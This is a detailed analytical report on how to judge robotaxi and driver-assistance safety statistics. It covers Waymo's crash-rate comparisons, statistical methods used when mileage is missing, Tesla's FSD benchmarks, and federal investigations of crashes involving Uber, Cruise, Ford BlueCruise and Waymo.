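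For deception to account for the whole 82% reduction in injury crashes, Waymo would have to have driven only about 49 million miles instead of the 271 million it reported, or have hidden about 840 crashes in which somebody was hurt. The injured people would have had lawyers, insurers and, in many cases, police reports, so fraud on that scale would be very hard to keep quiet. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect a smaller error, such as one that made a true reduction of 75% look like 82%.

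Police reports, insurance claims and a reading of crash narratives all point to a large reduction in injuries. Their agreement also strengthens the evidence, because the methods have different weaknesses. However, they all use Waymo's mileage figures, so an error in those figures would affect every comparison.

These results don't show how safe other companies' cars are. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox because it lacked their mileage data. It found 41 reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, 32 of them in San Francisco. With 32 crashes, Cruise would have needed about 13 million driverless miles in the city to match the human rate that IIHS used for the area, or about 5.5 million to match the higher rate for the county.

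## Comparisons when mileage is missing or not alike

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage city by city, but most other operators publish no figures that researchers can use. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that this leaves no common standard for judging the companies' safety claims. Researchers who lack mileage can still study what kinds of crashes a fleet has and which vehicle hit the other. Tesla reports billions of miles, but a human driver was supervising almost all of them, and they differ in several ways from the miles Tesla compares them with.

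### What a mix of crashes can show

The mix of crashes is the share that each type makes up of the total. It can't reveal how often a fleet crashes, as a made-up example shows:

| | Turning crashes per million miles | Other crashes per million miles | All crashes per million miles | Turning crashes as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Fleet A | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 10% |
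| Fleet B | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10% |

Fleet A crashes half as often as people and Fleet B two and a half times as often, but an analyst who had only their crash reports could not tell them apart. For any type of crash:

fleet's share ÷ human share = (fleet's rate for that type ÷ human rate for that type) ÷ (fleet's overall rate ÷ human overall rate)

This is 0.2 for both Fleet A (0.1 ÷ 0.5) and Fleet B (0.5 ÷ 2.5). If the overall rates are known from another study, the formula can convert a share back into a rate. Otherwise, it shows only which crash types are unusually common or rare among a fleet's crashes.

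A mix of crashes with no human comparison is even harder to interpret. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, searched about 2,400 federal crash records for conditions that tend to occur together. Most of the crashes happened between 2 p.m. and 7 p.m., in daylight and clear weather. That may be when the cars are most likely to crash, or just when they drive most.

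### Striking and being struck

When mileage is missing, traffic researchers can partly make up for it with a method called quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much a car was on the road from how often other drivers hit it. A car that drives twice as far should be hit from behind about twice as often, however good its own driver is.

Suppose a fleet drives *m* miles, runs into the back of other vehicles *a* times per mile, and is hit from behind *c* times per mile. Human drivers cover *M* miles, hit others *h* times per mile, and are themselves hit at the same rate *c*. The ratios of striking to struck vehicles are:

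fleet: *am* ÷ *cm* = *a* ÷ *c*

humans: *hM* ÷ *cM* = *h* ÷ *c*

Dividing the first by the second leaves *a* ÷ *h*, the fleet's rate of hitting others relative to the human rate, without requiring *m* or *M*. When two human drivers have a rear-end crash, one strikes and the other is struck, so the human ratio is 1 and *a* ÷ *h* equals the fleet's own ratio of striking to struck crashes. A fleet that hit 20 vehicles and was hit 100 times would have a ratio of 0.2, or 80% fewer striking crashes per mile than human drivers.

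The method depends on *c* being the same for both. If a fleet's abrupt braking makes other drivers hit it twice as often per mile, its ratio will be half what it should be, and the fleet will look better because of its bad driving. The ratio also doesn't measure crashes with pedestrians or lamp posts, which involve no other driver who could have been the one to strike.

Waymo's mileage makes it possible to test the assumption. The insurers' institute found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and that other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often. So *c* was far from the same for both. Quasi-induced exposure would have given 0.09 ÷ 0.60, or 0.15, which implies an 85% reduction instead of 91%. This error is modest and understates Waymo's advantage. A fleet that brakes more abruptly could easily be rear-ended more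 often than human drivers, and the method would then overstate its advantage.

### Jang's comparison of crash types

Jang applied both methods to every company that files federal reports on automated driving systems. The 3,773 filings from 2021 to 2026 covered 2,668 separate incidents reported as crashes on public roads with the automation on. Only five duplicate pairs remained after matching by NHTSA's incident number, so the incident number is more reliable than the agency's warning about it suggests. Jang then removed incidents that, according to the narratives, were not crashes, were on private property, or happened while a human was driving, which left 2,450.

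The comparison with human drivers uses only the 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, because the federal sample of police-reported crashes ends in 2024. Of these, 576 involved a car with no driver on board. Jang then used two tests to select the more serious crashes. The first required a tow, an airbag deployment or an injury that police would grade as at least evident. In the second, a language model was used to judge from the crash narrative whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

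However Jang defined a serious or a driverless crash, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

The formula above gives a rough rate for Waymo from the first result. Under the definition of "driverless" that selects almost only Waymo's crashes, the turning share was 0.09 to 0.32 times the human share. Waymo's overall rate of police-reportable crashes was 0.32 times the human rate in the insurers' study, so its rate of these turning crashes would be about 90% to 97% lower than the human rate. That is consistent with the 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections on Waymo's data page, though the studies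 compare Waymo with different groups of human drivers.

The single-vehicle result is the more reliable of the two. Separate fields on the federal form identify many of these crashes, and the language model found all 59 that they identify. It also wrongly added some others, so the true share is probably even lower. No field identifies a turn across another vehicle's path, so Jang made the extreme assumption that every crash between motor vehicles in which either one was turning left or making a U-turn was of this type. The ratio stayed below 1 in most versions, at 0.57 to 0.76, but rose to 1.24 when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the surroundings in which robotaxis drive. With that adjustment, the turning result depends on whether the model read the narratives correctly.

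In rear-end crashes, the driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. This is a striking ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with 1.0 for people. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, with an interval of 0 to 0.45. Other companies' driverless cars therefore also seem to have struck other vehicles less often than people do, but how much less is very uncertain.

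Jang also looked for signs that abrupt braking was leading to these collisions. In sideswipes and some kinds of junction crash, the automated car was stationary far more often than a human driver's car in the same position. But in rear-end crashes, 52% of the automated cars were stationary, compared with 65% of the human-driven ones. Jang takes this as a lack of evidence for the bias. The test is weak because a car that has just braked hard may still be rolling when it is hit. The insurers' finding that Waymo's cars were hit less often per mile is better evidence, at least for Waymo.

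The language model had trouble with the narratives because companies write them. The federal fields for the point of contact recorded the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes. From the narratives, the model classified it that way in only seven of them, even though it was instructed to ignore fault and consider only which part of each vehicle made contact. Jang therefore calculated the striking ratio from the fields. In 18% of the crashes with an airbag deployment, the narrative didn't mention the airbag and the model classified the crash as too minor to report.

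### Towing and the meaning of "driverless"

Other apparent differences disappeared when Jang stopped counting every tow as a sign of a serious crash. Before that change, automated cars seemed to have more than ten times the human share of crashes while reversing, and more than twice the human share of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way.

In the full set, the automated car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was the only one towed in 159. Damage alone would not produce such a lopsided count, since the automated car is usually stationary and hit by someone else. The likely reason, given in the RAVE checklist, is that a robotaxi may need towing after only slight damage. When Jang counted only crashes in which the other vehicle was towed, no reversing crashes remained, and the sideswipe share dropped to about a third of the human share.

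Companies also record driverless trips differently on the form. In the field for who was operating the car, Waymo enters "none" for a driverless trip, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who keeps only the "none" crashes from 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, and could easily mistake Waymo's record for the industry's. Including crashes with remote operators adds another 120, but a person may have been steering remotely in some of them. Jang reports results with and without these crashes.

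### A study that found more turning crashes

In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding seem to have reached the opposite result about turning. They compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles from California's police file, matching crashes in similar conditions. According to Jang, they found automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

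That study has crash data but no mileage for either side, so its figures are relative odds, not crashes per mile. A fleet that did much of its driving at dusk could have high odds for that time of day even if it drove well.

The two studies also count different things. Abdel-Aty and Ding included cars using driver assistance, with a person at the wheel, while Jang included only driverless cars. Abdel-Aty and Ding treated turning as one condition, but Jang separated turns across another vehicle's path from other turns, such as pulling out into traffic. Jang also tried to limit both the driverless and human-driven crashes to those serious enough for a police report. Automated vehicles in general could therefore have more trouble turning while driverless taxis have few collisions with oncoming traffic. Jang didn't check individual crashes to see whether this explains the difference.

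### Empty cars and rear-end crashes

In February 2026, the lobby group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety raised two objections to Waymo's statistics in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the group analyzed Waymo's federal filings and found that 45% of the crashes involved no passengers and that about 80% were rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers nationally. Cathy Chase, the group's president, argued that an empty car lowers the injury rate "by default", however well it drives. Waymo again replied that it also counts people outside its cars.

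In Jang's sample of 167 driverless crashes, 52% involved an empty car, based on the "no passenger in vehicle" option in a federal field about seat belts. Someone was hurt in 28.1% of the driverless crashes, compared with 65.6% of the human crashes, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Among the 80 driverless crashes in which the car had passengers, someone was hurt in 43.8%, which reduces the gap to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

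That is a large share, but it concerns injuries per crash, while most of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer crashes. If every empty car had carried someone, and people had been hurt as often as in the crashes with passengers, there would have been 0.438 ÷ 0.281, or 1.56, times as many injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to about 72%. This figure is rough because cars with passengers may drive at different times and on different roads from cars on their way to a pickup.

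Chase also objected to claiming a safety benefit from crashes with nobody in the car, when the service is meant to carry people. The objection is reasonable, and it applies to the mileage as well as the injuries. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles of any kind. If 45% of those miles were also empty, it would have about 1.2 per million miles with a passenger, which is still 68% below the human benchmark.

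The rear-end figure is a share of crashes, so it can't show that Waymo has more rear-end crashes than people do. Waymo has 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and the share of these crashes is high only because Waymo's rates for other types are even further below human rates.

It also matters which vehicle hit the other. The driverless car was the one behind in only about one rear-end crash in nine, a striking ratio of 0.121. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. In half of those, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

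### Tesla's report on supervised driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, brake, turn and change lanes on most roads. But it is a Level 2 system, like Ford's BlueCruise, so its crash rate reflects the combined performance of the driver and the software. When a driver takes the wheel and prevents a collision, the miles up to that moment still count as FSD miles without a crash.

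In November 2025 Tesla published its most detailed figures so far. Owners using FSD drove around 5 million miles for each major collision and 1.5 million for each minor one, according to O'Kane (2025), in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* gives lower figures, probably for driving off highways:

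| | FSD, miles per collision | Average US driver, miles per collision | Implied reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 2,900,000 | 505,000 | 83% |
| Minor | 986,000 | 178,000 | 82% |

A major collision is one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deployed. Tesla attributes the collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. Tesla counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, which Koopman calls good practice in *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

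Tesla counts crashes differently for its human benchmark. According to its website, it divides the number of vehicles involved in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed by the miles driven by all American vehicles. If two cars collide and one is towed but no airbag deploys, both count toward the benchmark, but the same crash in a Tesla would not count as a major collision.

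In a letter to NHTSA published in June (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out that Tesla could have used federal data on airbag deployments instead. They drew on a Reuters investigation that, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*, found that Tesla's statistics were inflated by a factor of three. If the human rate in the table's first row were three times too high, the 83% reduction would shrink to 48%.

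Federal data don't split these crashes between highways and other roads the way Tesla does, so the company uses the split from manually driven Teslas. It estimates the benchmark for minor collisions by multiplying the benchmark for major ones by the number of minor collisions per major collision in manually driven Teslas. The figures for the "average US driver" in the second row are therefore based partly on Tesla drivers.

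Tesla acknowledges that these assumptions could push the benchmark either way. One error probably makes the company look worse, because its sensors can record crashes that are never reported to the police, while the benchmark includes only those that are. But Tesla can also miss crashes. The senators noted that it receives no data from a collision violent enough to destroy a car's communications, as has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

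Tesla's five-second rule can also leave out crashes that FSD helped cause. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before hitting it, the federal order, which has a 30-second window, would require a report, but Tesla would not count the crash against FSD. Tesla would presumably count it as a manual-driving crash instead, which would lower FSD's crash rate and raise the manual rate it is compared with. The effect may be small, since probably few drivers struggle for that long before a crash, but Tesla could show how large it is by publishing FSD's crash rate under both windows.

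### Roads, cars and drivers

Tesla has made similar claims for years about Autopilot, its simpler system, which drivers use mostly on highways. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* cites Tesla's figures of one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it in the third quarter of 2025, a crash rate 84% lower with Autopilot.

Differences in road mix alone can account for much of a gap between two crash rates. Suppose every driver averages 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on other roads. Drivers who do 90% of their miles on highways will average 0.65 crashes per million miles, and drivers who do 30% there will average 1.55. The first group's rate is 58% lower, even though both groups are equally safe on each type of road.

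When Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures for road type and driver age, most or all of Autopilot's apparent advantage over manual driving disappeared. Tesla's newer reports partly address this problem by separating highways from other roads, but they don't adjust for age.

Comparisons with the national average also have to account for differences between the cars. The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023) reports 0.31 crashes per million miles for Teslas using FSD off highways, against a US average of 1.53. But the rate for Teslas without any active safety features in use was already less than half the US average, so automation can't explain that part of the gap. Newer cars explain some of it, though Swiss Re's insurance data suggest that recent models have only about a fifth fewer injury claims. Different ways of counting crashes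 and different drivers probably explain much of the rest.

Tesla argues that the fairest comparison is between FSD and its own cars under manual control, with the same sensors recording both. This is much better than the national benchmark. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for approval in Europe, gives the results by type of road. The last column is calculated from the other two:

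| Major collisions per mile | FSD against manual driving with active safety | FSD against manual driving without it | Manual driving with active safety against manual driving without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial roads | 69% fewer | 90% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Urban collector roads | 50% fewer | 74% fewer | 48% fewer |
| Local streets | 40% fewer | 71% fewer | 52% fewer |

On highways, FSD had 45% fewer major collisions than manual driving with active safety, according to EVwire.

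The last column is a reason for caution. It would be remarkable if active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, prevented two-thirds of all airbag crashes on arterial roads. The two groups of manual drivers probably also differ in who they are or when they drive. If so, a similar difference could explain much of FSD's advantage too.

Tesla concedes that it doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Someone who turns it off in heavy rain or before an awkward junction drives the hardest miles manually. Tesla describes its results as associations, not proof of cause.

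One remedy would be to compare the crash rates of owners who have FSD with those of similar owners who don't, counting all their miles whether or not the system was on. Owners' choice of when to use FSD would then not bias the comparison, and there would be no need to decide whether a crash counts against FSD if the system switched off seconds before impact. Buyers might still differ from other owners, but giving a free trial to randomly chosen owners would largely solve that.

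The dossier also describes 793,000 miles of testing in eight European countries, with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". That wording excludes crashes that other people caused, so the result can't be compared with a benchmark that includes them. The people at the wheel were also Tesla's own engineering drivers.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's driverless taxis should be easier to judge than FSD because no human takes over, but little information about them is public. Tesla told California's utilities commission that all the cars in its ride service in the state operate at Level 2 with a person in the driver's seat, so none of their miles are driverless.

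In February, Fortune (2026) reported five more crashes of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. Two cars reversed into fixed objects, at 1 and 2 miles per hour. Another collided with a heavy truck at 4 miles per hour, a fourth was stationary when it and a bus collided, and a fifth drove straight into a fixed object at 17 miles per hour. The article concluded that, by Tesla's own figures, the cars were four times worse than human drivers.

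That comparison probably repeats Tesla's mistake in reverse. Tesla's dossier describes its less severe collisions as events that nearly set off the restraints, while the federal file also includes much lighter contacts, such as reversing into a post at one mile per hour. Of the five crashes, perhaps only the one at 17 miles per hour would have counted in the benchmark. The crashes may still point to a real weakness, since the driverless cars in Jang's data rarely hit fixed objects. But outsiders can't easily find out what went wrong, because Tesla regularly redacts its crash narratives.

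David Zipper of MIT wrote early in 2026 that nobody knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2026). The insurers' study has since largely answered that question for Waymo, but not for Tesla. Tesla's robotaxis had driven a million miles without a monitor by September. Average drivers would have about three injury crashes over that distance, at the human rate in Waymo's benchmark for Austin. A fleet as safe as those drivers would have one or no injury crashes about 16% of the time, so Tesla would need to have had none to show any improvement, and would need several million more miles to show how large the improvement was.

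## What crash investigations add

A crash rate can show that a fleet crashes less often than people do, but not why a particular crash happened or whether the same fault could cause another. Two federal agencies do most of the investigating in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studies selected accidents in depth, and NHTSA looks for defects that a company has to repair.

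### How the NTSB works

The NTSB is an independent agency that does not write rules for cars. In letters to the Transportation Department, NHTSA and Ford, NTSB (2026) describes its job as investigating every civil aviation accident and "significant events" in other kinds of transport. Federal law lets it choose its highway cases in cooperation with the states. It investigates only a small number of highway crashes each year, typically ones that were very severe or raise a wider safety question. Crashes involving new technology often qualify.

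The NTSB invites organizations with useful technical knowledge to join an investigation as "parties". In one of its two open Waymo cases, the parties are Waymo and the local school district; in the other, they are Waymo and the local police. Parties supply records and help establish the facts, but only NTSB staff write the analysis. This gives investigators access to the engineers who understand the software, but it also makes investigators rely on the company for much of the evidence.

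The board usually publishes a preliminary report with the basic facts after about a month. Later it opens a public docket, which can contain interviews, photographs and vehicle data. Finally, its members vote on recommendations and on a probable cause, which is the formal finding on why the accident happened. Koopman expects the school-bus investigation to take 12 to 24 months.

The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations, but it asks for a reply within 90 days and grades the replies. In 2017 it asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report crashes and miles driven with automated control systems switched on, which would have filled one of the largest gaps in the data. In March 2026 the NTSB closed that recommendation, classifying it as "unacceptable action" and superseded. It made three new recommendations to NHTSA, on crash notification, data recorders and driver monitoring, but none covers mileage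 reporting.

### How NHTSA looks for defects

NHTSA investigates whether a population of vehicles has a safety defect. Its Office of Defects Investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, may move on to a longer engineering analysis, and can order a recall if the company won't start one itself. Neither an investigation nor a recall requires that anyone has been hurt. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that, according to NHTSA, could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo had no remedy ready, so it restricted freeway driving in the meantime.

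NHTSA can open an investigation with very little evidence. In its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the only incident on file came from a media report in Atlanta. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the investigators thought there had very likely been others.

NHTSA can also demand evidence, and companies that don't answer can face civil penalties. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the software version in each school-bus incident, video starting at least 30 seconds before it, any contact with remote staff, and a rendering of the paths the software had planned for the car and predicted for other road users. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a violation rate.

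A recall means something different for a robotaxi than for a family car, because the company owns its robotaxis and can update them without involving anyone else. Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix on November 17, 2025 and filed the recall on December 10, so the recall was mainly a public record of a repair the company thought it had completed.

### The death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. Uber was developing the car's automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

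The NTSB's 2019 report found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an emergency but then waited one second, because Uber had added a delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms.

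Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the automated system was on. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking active, in 20 variations of how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had recently gone from two people in each car to one. The board listed two further factors, that Herzberg was impaired by drugs when she crossed and that Arizona's oversight of testing was limited.

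Uber's crash record would have given little warning of the one-second delay in its software. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. Someone reading that record might reasonably have concluded that other drivers were the main danger. An engineer who read the software's design documents could have found the delay before the fatal crash.

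The NTSB's other completed case involving a developmental automated system was much less serious. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas that crashed in 2017 on its first day with passengers. A truck reversed into it, so most crash statistics would treat the shuttle as the struck vehicle. The board mainly blamed the truck driver but also found that the shuttle's attendant wasn't in a position to take manual control in an emergency.

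### Cruise's second movement

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The NTSB didn't investigate the crash. The most detailed public account came from a law firm and an engineering consultancy that Cruise had hired. The engineers found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had then driven on to clear the lane, as it was programmed to do. They also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

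The dragging was the part of the crash that the software could most easily have avoided, but it doesn't affect an injury-crash rate. The first impact had already injured the woman, so this would have counted as one injury crash even if the car had stayed where it was. The dragging changes the count only in statistics that separate severe injuries from minor ones.

Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven, that rate would produce about 3 to 27 such collisions. Even 27 would be hard to notice among the roughly 1,000 injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

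The case also showed that crash reports can omit important facts. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA under the federal reporting order left out the dragging, so an analyst using them would have counted the crash correctly but not known how the pedestrian was dragged. The omission came to light because state officials eventually saw the full video. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and its 2024 consent order with NHTSA included a $1.5 million penalty.

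### Crashes that carmakers don't hear about

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 miles per hour hit a stationary car on a freeway and killed that car's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 miles per hour in a 45-mile-per-hour work zone hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford's driver nor the Ford itself braked.

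In each case, another driver had swerved around the stopped vehicles moments earlier, so a human driver could have avoided them, at least with some luck. The San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone.

The investigators found faults in the part of BlueCruise that was supposed to keep drivers attentive. A brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without a warning. It also couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight. A crash rate for BlueCruise would reflect both these faults and how well its drivers drove, without separating the two.

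The finding that affects crash statistics most widely is that carmakers miss some crashes. Ford's cars send data to the company, but not direct signs of a crash such as an airbag deployment, so Ford learned of these crashes late. The NTSB also found that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and where they got their information. It concluded that NHTSA's data on such crashes is "likely not comprehensive".

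If a carmaker hears about only half of its reportable crashes, its cars will appear twice as safe as they are, even if its mileage figures are exact. The NTSB now wants NHTSA to require new cars with driver assistance to notify their manufacturer automatically after a reportable crash.

### Waymo and the school buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. After the Atlanta incident, Austin's school district checked its bus camera video for Waymos. It found at least 20 illegal passes since the school year began in August 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The bus drivers hadn't reported any of them.

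Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars are designed to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how they predict what other road users will do. As a result, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on to get out of its way.

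If that is right, a new release broke something that had worked before. Waymo's monitoring caught the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and continued past a stop arm. Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault, all for incidents between late September and mid-November, and knew of no collisions.

The explanation may be incomplete. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, notes that in many of the videos the cars never visibly stopped or even slowed down, which doesn't fit a car that yields and then drives on. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the district also reported five passes in November after an earlier software update.

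An incident on January 12, 2026, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a five-lane road. Several people then drove past. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no. The car went ahead while the stop arms were still out, and another driver followed it.

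Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by humans. A tally of violations would count the Waymo the same as the others, although it had stopped correctly and then passed because of a person's mistake. Changing only the car's judgement about blocking buses wouldn't have prevented this. The incident also complicates comparing machines with people, because a driverless fleet's record can include errors by the humans who help it.

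The NTSB had published no probable cause by September, but on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query is an investigation into whether a recall worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

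Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. NHTSA says most of them came after the fix, but at least 14 of the 24 passes Austin had counted by January seem to have come before it, so the agency probably knows of incidents that haven't been made public. Waymo replies that it has improved its cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but school buses mostly don't run in summer, and many districts lack cameras that would catch a violation.

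### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. This is presumably one of the seven crashes in Waymo's statistics that injured a pedestrian.

According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran into the road between her car and the SUV ahead. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 miles per hour. The speed limit was 25, but a 15-mile-per-hour school zone had ended about 40 feet before where it hit her.

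This account differs from the first reports, in which the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. A line of cars outside a school at drop-off time is arguably a clearer sign than a double-parked SUV that a child might appear.

Waymo says its car braked hard and was going less than 6 miles per hour when it hit the child. Based on its model of an attentive driver, Waymo says such a driver would have hit her at about 14. That comparison takes the car's speed before braking as given, but NHTSA asks in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) whether the car used "appropriate caution" so close to a school.

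A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes 17² − 6², or 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 takes 15², or 225. A car travelling at 15 that braked just as hard at the same spot would have stopped barely short of the girl. This rough calculation relies on Waymo's figure for the speed at impact, which the NTSB has not yet published.

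NHTSA is also examining what the Waymo did after the crash, the stage at which Cruise's car failed. The Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote worker called emergency services and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police. Both federal investigations were still open in the latest available records, and neither agency had said whether the car should have approached more slowly.

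### A human rate for passing school buses

Investigations alone can't show whether people do any better than the self-driving cars in these cases. The NTSB picks cases because they are unusual, and very few human crashes get as much attention as the Santa Monica crash did. Five drivers broke the law beside the same bus as the Waymo, and no federal agency is studying why. Violations that don't lead to a crash are even harder to compare, because almost nobody counts how many people commit per mile.

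School buses are one of the few exceptions. Each year, the state directors of school transport ask bus drivers to count illegal passes on a single day. In 2026, 101,334 drivers counted 56,024 passes, or 0.55 per bus, which the directors scaled up to 38.4 million a year (School Bus Fleet, *2026 NASDPTS Survey*). Like crash rates, these rates vary by place. Texas bus drivers reported an average of 1.3 passes each on one day in April 2024, according to TexEdNews' *Survey*, about twice that year's national average of 0.68.

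This is a rate per bus, which can't be compared with a rate for cars. The researcher Michael Hout, quoted in School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'*, wants surveys to record legal stops too. The following made-up figures show why. All three rows fit the national average of 0.55 passes per bus per day:

| Vehicles a day that must stop for the bus | Share that pass it illegally |
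|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8% |
| 60 | 0.9% |
| 200 | 0.3% |

The number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars met is also unknown. If they had met 500 in Austin by January, 24 passes would be a rate of 4.8%, higher than the human rate in every row of the table. If they had met 10,000, the rate would be 0.24%, lower than the human rate in every row.

Without these figures, critics have compared violations per vehicle. Koopman compares 24 passes by about 200 Waymos, or 12%, with roughly 1% for human drivers in Austin, which makes Waymo's rate about 12 times as high. *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, in School Transportation News, puts Waymo's passes per vehicle at 65 times the human rate. The second ratio is more than five times the first, although both concern the same city and school year.

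Neither ratio accounts for how much a taxi drives, either. In October 2025, Waymo's fleet of about 2,000 cars was covering two million miles a week. That is 52,000 miles a year for each car, about 4.5 times as far as the average American vehicle travels. Dividing by 4.5 reduces Koopman's ratio from 12 to less than 3, and the other from 65 to about 14. Waymo probably still did worse than people per mile, but it is unclear by how much. Its cars may also have met more or fewer buses per mile than human drivers did.

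Koopman adds that human drivers learn from their tickets, since about 98% of those caught in Austin in the first semester weren't caught again. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if only about 1% of drivers are caught in a semester, around 99% of those ticketed would avoid a second ticket even if the first had taught them nothing.

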